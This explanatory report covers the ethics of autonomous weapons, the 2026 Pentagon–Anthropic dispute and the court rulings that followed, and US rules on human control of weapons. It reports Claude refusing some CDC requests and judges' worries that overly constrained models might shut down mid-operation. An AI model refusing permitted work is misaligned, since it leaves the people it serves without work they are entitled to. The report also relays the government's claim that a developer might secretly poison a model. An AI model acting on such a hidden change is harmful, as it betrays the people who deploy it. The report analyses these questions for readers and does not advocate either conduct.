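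Heyns argues that the way a decision to kill is made can matter even though a soldier hit by a missile is just as dead whether a pilot or a program launched it. Many lawyers consider a mandatory death penalty a violation of the right to life because the legislature decides on death in advance, without considering the individual case. Even a prisoner who would have been sentenced to death anyway loses something when nobody considers whether to spare him. Heyns also thinks people would reject computers as criminal judges even if lawyers could not tell their rulings from a human judge's.

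Ordinary weapons often kill without anyone considering the victim, which is a harder problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a hill may never see the people on it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise human dignity and concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone. Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process, though not necessarily before each shot. On that view, the commander who thought carefully about the radar stations may have done enough. Asaro's stricter version would forbid her drone, but it would also make much use of artillery morally doubtful.

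The argument seems stronger outside war. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Heyns used the phrase "affront to human dignity" about unmanned force in law enforcement. A police officer usually faces a particular person and can ask what he is doing, and a benefits official has one claimant's file in front of her. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions on deportation, eviction and healthcare, because due process includes the right to ask whether a rule fits one's own case. A claimant can ask this of an official who has the power to change the decision.

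### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers. People commit atrocities partly out of fear, exhaustion or a desire for revenge, which machines need not have. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot in self-defense, while a robot could wait to see what the man takes out, because losing a robot is less serious than losing a soldier. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that violates the laws of war.

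If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human crews do, banning them would lead to more deaths. For example, if crews would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 60, a ban would lead to 40 more deaths. Heyns himself calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low", but he still opposes full autonomy in this case. That means accepting those 40 deaths for the sake of dignity, which the civilians would probably not agree to.

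Asaro answers that the laws of war require judgment and can't be applied by a program as a set of sorting rules. For example, to decide whether a farmer with a rifle has lost his protection as a civilian, someone must judge whether his action would do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether he means to help one side in the war or is only defending his family. Asaro was writing in 2012 about programs with mostly fixed instructions. Frontier models handle questions of interpretation much better, so this part of his answer is weaker now. He also has a moral objection that does not depend on how well the machine performs.

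A more practical reply is that the ethical governor does not require an autonomous weapon. An army could put it on a weapon that a soldier controls, which would fire only when the soldier decides to shoot and the program detects no violation. That could prevent many atrocities and keep a person responsible. The army would miss some legitimate targets when the soldier or the program was wrongly cautious. The arrangement would also fail where there is no time or radio link for a person to decide, but Arkin's case for full autonomy would then apply only to those situations.

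Arkin's comparison also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. Asaro warns that governments may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing would also erode the moral restraint of the people who carry it out, partly by making it routine. If machines halve the wrongful deaths per strike but the army orders three times as many strikes, wrongful deaths rise by half. Nobody knows whether that would happen. To support his argument, Arkin needs evidence about how armies would use such weapons as well as how accurately the weapons shoot.

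### The people who could refuse

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the values the company wants the model to have, contains a different kind of argument. It concerns what a government could do with machines that work perfectly:

1. People who seize or abuse power have needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, police officers and clerks.
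2. These people can refuse, and rulers who expect refusals have to hold back.
3. AI can do the work of many of them.
4. So replacing them with AI removes a check on power, unless something else takes its place.

The second premise has some historical support. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worried that a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

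The passage on democratic values in Amodei's February statement is about mass surveillance of Americans, and the statement does not make this argument about weapons. The US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei says that where such surveillance is legal, it is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

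The two arguments are related, because labour used to limit surveillance as well. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people, and still relied on many more informants. A government that could do the same work with software would depend on far fewer employees. However, requiring a person to approve each search might not protect anyone if the system's purpose was to spy on the whole population. This is presumably why Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance entirely instead of asking for human supervision.

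Rulers can also choose supervisors for their obedience. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway. A president who wanted to use drones against protesters would be very unlikely to choose a known dissenter to operate them.

This objection is strongest when there are few supervisors. Suppose each officer independently has a 2% chance of refusing an illegal order or reporting it to a journalist. With 500 officers, at least one will almost certainly do so, but with ten the chance is only 18%. If the government selects people so loyal that each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one acts falls to 39% with 500 officers and 1% with ten. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what their comrades do, and a single refusal often achieves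 nothing. But finding ten loyal people is clearly easier than finding 500.

Restraining power therefore takes more human supervisors than keeping someone responsible does. If one officer watches 1,000 drones, a court has somebody to prosecute, but she is a weak check on a president, who needs to persuade or replace only her.

The constitution also suggests that Claude itself could act as a check by refusing. It compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and it instructs Claude to refuse illegitimate requests even from Anthropic. If this worked, it could replace some of the lost human refusals. But all copies of a model would tend to make the same decision, and whoever trains the model decides what it refuses. A government could also switch to a more obedient model.

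### Refusing to take part

A supplier that thinks a use is wrong might refuse to help with it, even if it accepts that the use is legal. The argument is that people who knowingly help with something wrong share responsibility for it, even if the law permits it. Amodei expressed this view when he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms.

In March 2026, fourteen scholars made a religious version of the case in a brief supporting Anthropic in a federal appeals court (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They argued that a use of a tool may be legal and technically possible without being appropriate. They oppose mass surveillance partly because it treats people as sources of data, and partly because it moves power from families and local communities to a remote central authority.

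Their case against autonomous weapons is stricter than Anthropic's. They argue that a just act of war requires a particular human judgment that the force is proportionate and spares noncombatants, and they do not think pattern matching can replace that judgment. They would therefore oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

Refusing can matter even if, as a critic could say, the drones will fly anyway with another company's model, perhaps a worse one. People do not usually accept that excuse from someone who helps with a wrong, and a refusal can also lead others to reconsider. The critic has a better point when the only capable supplier refuses. One of several suppliers would only inconvenience the government by refusing, but a sole supplier in effect vetoes a lawful policy, and a private company's conscience is a poor basis for a veto. Amodei partly addressed this by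 accepting that the Pentagon may choose another contractor and offering to help with the transition. That leaves open whether a company may set binding limits on a government that keeps using its product.

The complicity argument also depends on a separate reason to think unsupervised use is wrong, because it covers only what a supplier may do once it has that reason. A company with bad moral views could use the same argument to refuse something harmless.

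### Which arguments outlast better machines?

The table shows what would happen to each argument if a future model identified targets and assessed benefit claims more accurately than trained people in every situation anyone had thought to test.

| Argument | If machines outperform people |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Lapses |
| Responsibility | Remains for Sparrow, but Simpson and Müller would allow the weapon if it also met their other conditions |
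| Meaningful control | Tracking gets easier, but someone must still understand the system and answer for it |
| Dignity | Remains |
| Restraint on power | Remains and may grow stronger |
| Complicity | Depends on why the supplier thinks the use is wrong |
| Arkin's case for autonomy | Grows stronger |

The argument that human supervision restrains power may grow stronger as drones become more reliable. A drone that never hits the wrong person would also be very good at finding a dissident, while a government might hesitate to use an unreliable one.

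Anthropic's two limits fall on opposite sides of this division. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons only until the models and safeguards are good enough, and he does not mention dignity or a responsibility gap. The theologians' brief attributes a broader concern to the company, that handing such decisions to machines could separate moral responsibility from human judgment, but this is not in Amodei's statement. No improvement in the technology would remove his objection to mass domestic surveillance, because better models would make the surveillance more thorough.

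In its principles for national security work, OpenAI requires AI to be reliable enough for its purpose, which better models could achieve. It also requires people to keep legal accountability and moral responsibility for the outcome, and warns that AI can concentrate state power. More accurate models would not remove the concerns about responsibility and state power. But OpenAI accepts some limits set in advance, so a commander might satisfy the principles without approving each attack. OpenAI also says that its list of unsupported uses reflects its current understanding of the technology, and that the principles may change.

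## What did the Pentagon demand of Anthropic, and what have the courts decided?

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits. The government then declared the company a risk to national security, told every federal agency to stop using its products and ordered Claude's removal from military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled in August that the government had acted illegally, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon order excluding Claude.

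### Claude's work for the military

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. According to Amodei, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used them for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

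The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out many of the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon and the company signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records show no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

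Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was only a contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or enforce the policy by technical means.

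### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also said the department would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*.

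Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Anthropic accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, but not the mass surveillance of people in the United States.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Anthropic accepted partially autonomous weapons, but not ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely".

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides could still easily have disagreed later about what the limits covered. Suppose the Pentagon bought location records for every phone in a border county and had Claude search them for smugglers. Its lawyers might call this a lawful search for a few criminals, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance of everyone in the county. Anthropic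 could claim a breach of contract under its own terms, but its opinion would not matter if the contract allowed "any lawful use".

The negotiators also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, says that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Michael later said Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the December proposal as an offer to relax that policy. Both descriptions may be fair. The possibility of an exception is better for a commander than a flat ban, but a commander under attack can hardly wait for a company to approve one.

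### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

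Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs.

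Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not strictly contradictory, since an army can fear a supplier because it depends on that supplier's product. But they would have opposite effects. The first would remove Claude from military systems, and the second would keep it there by force.

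At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with it. Taken literally, the ban would have made an aircraft manufacturer choose between selling to the Air Force and letting its accountants use Claude.

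Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury and the State Department ended their use of Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered that Claude be blocked on its network. The day after the President's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

### The designations and the phase-out

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the deal fell through.

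In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, regardless of what Hegseth had posted. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message that attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI.

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the period ended in early September.

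The removal was evidently unfinished a few days before that. On 27 August Lin wrote about the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use", and government lawyers had argued in the same case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Other parts of the government were meanwhile adopting newer Anthropic models. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

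A slow phase-out is consistent with the Pentagon's fears being sincere. Replacing software during a war takes time, and a cautious department might accept some risk from Claude to avoid a greater one from removing it overnight. Adopting a new Anthropic model is harder to reconcile with those fears.

### Why there are two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, to protect the Pentagon from attacks through its technology suppliers, such as a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in a network router. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can also use it.

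| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Warning to the supplier | The law itself does not require one | Required beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
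| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

The California case also covered the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the D.C. Circuit case covered only the designation under § 4713.

Anthropic won the first ruling in California on 26 March, when Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the government from acting until the judge has decided the case. The measures were so broad that, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (2026), the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude chatbot for customer service could not have been a defence contractor.

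On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, much more than the $200 million agreement was worth, because many of its business customers also work for the government.

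### Lin's ruling on the evidence

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That would be a good reason to remove Claude if it were possible, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it.

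The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. They said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

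This is a serious point, but it applies equally to other developers' models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it had to explain why it distrusted Anthropic in particular.

It relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. That model had stricter safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop it.

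Lin concluded that the government had no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models. She read § 3252 as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term. Anthropic had announced its objections in advance and offered to help install a competitor's product, which an enemy planning sabotage would not usually do.

### Was it punishment for speech?

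The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say about public affairs. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

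Lin found that the government had more or less stated its motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk.

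She also relied on a concession by the government's lawyers, who said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took this to mean that signing would not have spared the company punishment. This seems to be one of the weaker parts of her reasoning. On 24 February Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused his terms, which suggests that signing would have prevented it. The lawyers' later theory may reflect the difficulty of defending the designation more than Hegseth's reasons for making it.

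Lin's conclusion is much stronger for the wider measures. A dispute about military contract terms might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why an aircraft manufacturer's accountants should stop. Courts usually give the government more freedom when it chooses its contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that these measures went far beyond choosing a contractor, and that they would be illegal even under the more lenient test for contracting decisions.

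### The steps Hegseth skipped

Lin also found that the government violated Anthropic's right to due process, because it damaged the company's reputation and shut it out of federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. Anthropic saw Michael's memo only after it had sued. Advance notice might have mattered, since the company could have explained that it cannot switch off an installed model.

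The government can act first and explain later in an emergency, such as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Lin found no such urgency here, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and decides for itself when to install a new version.

Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed any alternatives. One obvious alternative was to use the ordinary contracting rules to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

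Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only provisional steps. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that the court should not take the post announcing the ban literally, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

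### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Lin had looked mainly for signs of sabotage, while the majority asked whether the Pentagon could count on Claude to follow instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority noted that this training had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also gave weight to the dispute about the overseas operation, which they thought left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court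 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. On procedure, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone notice in urgent cases. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

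The majority also thought judges should not weigh these dangers themselves. It wrote that the President and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

### Judge Henderson's objections

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing on 19 May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She also said that Congress had written the law with hostile nations and other bad actors in mind, and that Anthropic did not seem to fit that description, Courthouse News reported.

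According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case, she argued in dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would support the majority's result and contradict what she said in May, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

Katsas and Rao took a different view at the same hearing. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The three judges therefore disagreed mostly about whether an unpredictable product is enough to justify the label, or whether the law requires a supplier with bad intentions.

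### How far do the two rulings conflict?

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One law refers to an "adversary", which is hard to call a company for refusing a contract term, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly includes Anthropic. On a literal reading, training a model to refuse certain requests could also count as manipulating how a product works.

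All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so if that training alone made Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon could designate any of its AI suppliers as one. It would still have to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but that requirement would do little to limit the department if courts accepted its word.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The word "sabotage" and the phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function" do suggest that Congress was thinking of enemies. The majority's best answer is that a failed operation is just as dangerous even if the supplier meant well. That is true, but it seems a better reason to stop buying a product than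 to put its maker in the same legal category as a saboteur.

The majority's evidence also fits the contract dispute poorly. Anthropic's two limits were promises about use, and they could not make Claude shut down. A refusal during an operation would come from Claude's training, which would have been the same on 28 February even if Amodei had signed the day before. The Pentagon could reply that the company's insistence on the limits showed how it might train later models. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and the Pentagon can test a new model before installing it.

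The two rulings on free speech conflict only in part, because the courts reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and a contract dispute is a plausible motive for that. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic, which a contract dispute does not explain. But she found that the narrower designation under § 3252 was retaliation too. Hegseth made that designation and the one before the D.C. Circuit on the same day, after the same quarrel, so the courts do disagree about his motive.

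### What the Pentagon can still do

Neither court requires the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and she left it able to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. Her ruling stops the government from enforcing the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under § 3252. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

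Consider a fictional aerospace company that uses Claude for three things:

| Use of Claude | Under Hegseth's post | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting drone footage for the Air Force | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writing satellite software for NASA | Forbidden | Allowed, unless NASA lawfully chooses otherwise |
| Answering customers' emails | Forbidden | Allowed |

The Pentagon gets much of its AI through other companies, so if it merely cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic, it could still receive Claude inside a contractor's product. The designation prevents that. Lin thought ordinary contracting rules could probably have dealt with subcontractors too, and she noted that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo.

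The remaining designation may also affect companies it doesn't legally cover. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February announcements. Some of them may decide that using a different model is easier than asking a lawyer whether the designation applies to them.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

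Anthropic had unusual support when the three judges first heard the case. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and other former national security officials backed briefs supporting the company, as did 149 former judges and some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Only one outside brief, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. The number of briefs has no legal weight, but it is hard to accuse the former officers of being indifferent to whether military operations succeed.

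Technology companies worry about the precedent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling and argues that it leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association, had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so its criticism was to be expected. Still, a firm that sells the Pentagon satellite images or translation software might now wonder whether it can safely insist on a contract term the department dislikes.

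The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. That is a small sample, and the court could agree to rehear the case without changing the result.

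In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When Lin made her final decision in August, the government asked her to delay the permanent injunction for seven days. She refused because the government had already complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

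## How much human supervision does the law already require?

A contract that allows "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and US law rarely requires a person to approve a machine's decision. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy allows them after a special review. Civilian law is stricter in some areas, mostly for decisions that deny someone something.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

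The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment before the attack, by assessing the situation and deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop.

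How much supervision is required depends largely on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated.

If a commander selects three known radar stations and sends a drone to destroy them, the drone is semi-autonomous. If she tells it to destroy any radar station it finds inside a marked area, it is autonomous. She doesn't have to approve each strike in either case, but the autonomous drone normally has to pass a senior review before the military can use it. It must also stay within the time and area she intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.

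The directive's category is wider than Anthropic's because it includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. According to an article in Just Security, people routinely confuse such terms. This may explain how the Pentagon could say it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement and still reject Anthropic's limit. A commander who launches a drone and then loses contact with it has been involved in the Pentagon's sense, but nobody is in or on the loop when the drone fires.

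### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the second review, the officials must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that operators have clear procedures for switching it off, and that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

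A new version of a weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. This could be a burden for weapons built on frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun seems to fit the second exemption.

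The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive neither defines such a need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the human-judgment standard and the separate duty to have lawyers review the weapon still apply, but senior officials do not check that either has been met. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

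The Pentagon's public standard for weapon reliability is about as vague as Amodei's "not reliable enough". The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds but contains no numbers.

The directive also has large gaps. It excludes cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, and Human Rights Watch notes that it does not bind the CIA. It would probably not cover a model that reads drone footage and suggests targets to an officer, if the model is separate from any weapon. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that militaries already use AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain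 from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

### The overdue revision

The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days. He must also report to them each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

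On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but the update could still keep that phrase and might even define it.

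A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" because it trusts the directive therefore relies on a document its customer can rewrite. Breaching the directive also probably would not make a use unlawful, since the directive is the department's instruction to its own staff.

### What the laws of war add

The laws of war bind American forces regardless of the directive. Their principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution limit what an army can leave to a machine, though no general rule requires a person to approve each attack.

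Distinction means that forces may attack only fighters and military objects. They must spare civilians, as well as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Forces may not use a weapon where they cannot direct it at lawful targets, so the same drone could be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Destroying a radar station might justify some risk to a nearby farmhouse if fifty aircraft have to fly past the station tonight, but not if the army plans no flights there. A drone's sensors would detect the same radar station in both cases. The commander knows the plan and can make this judgment before launch, but only if she has a fair idea of who will be near the target when the drone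 arrives.

Precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. They must also call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose a school bus breaks down beside the radar station forty minutes after launch. A pilot might see it and turn away. If the drone has no radio link, it must recognise the bus and break off by itself, or the commander must have chosen a time and place where buses don't go.

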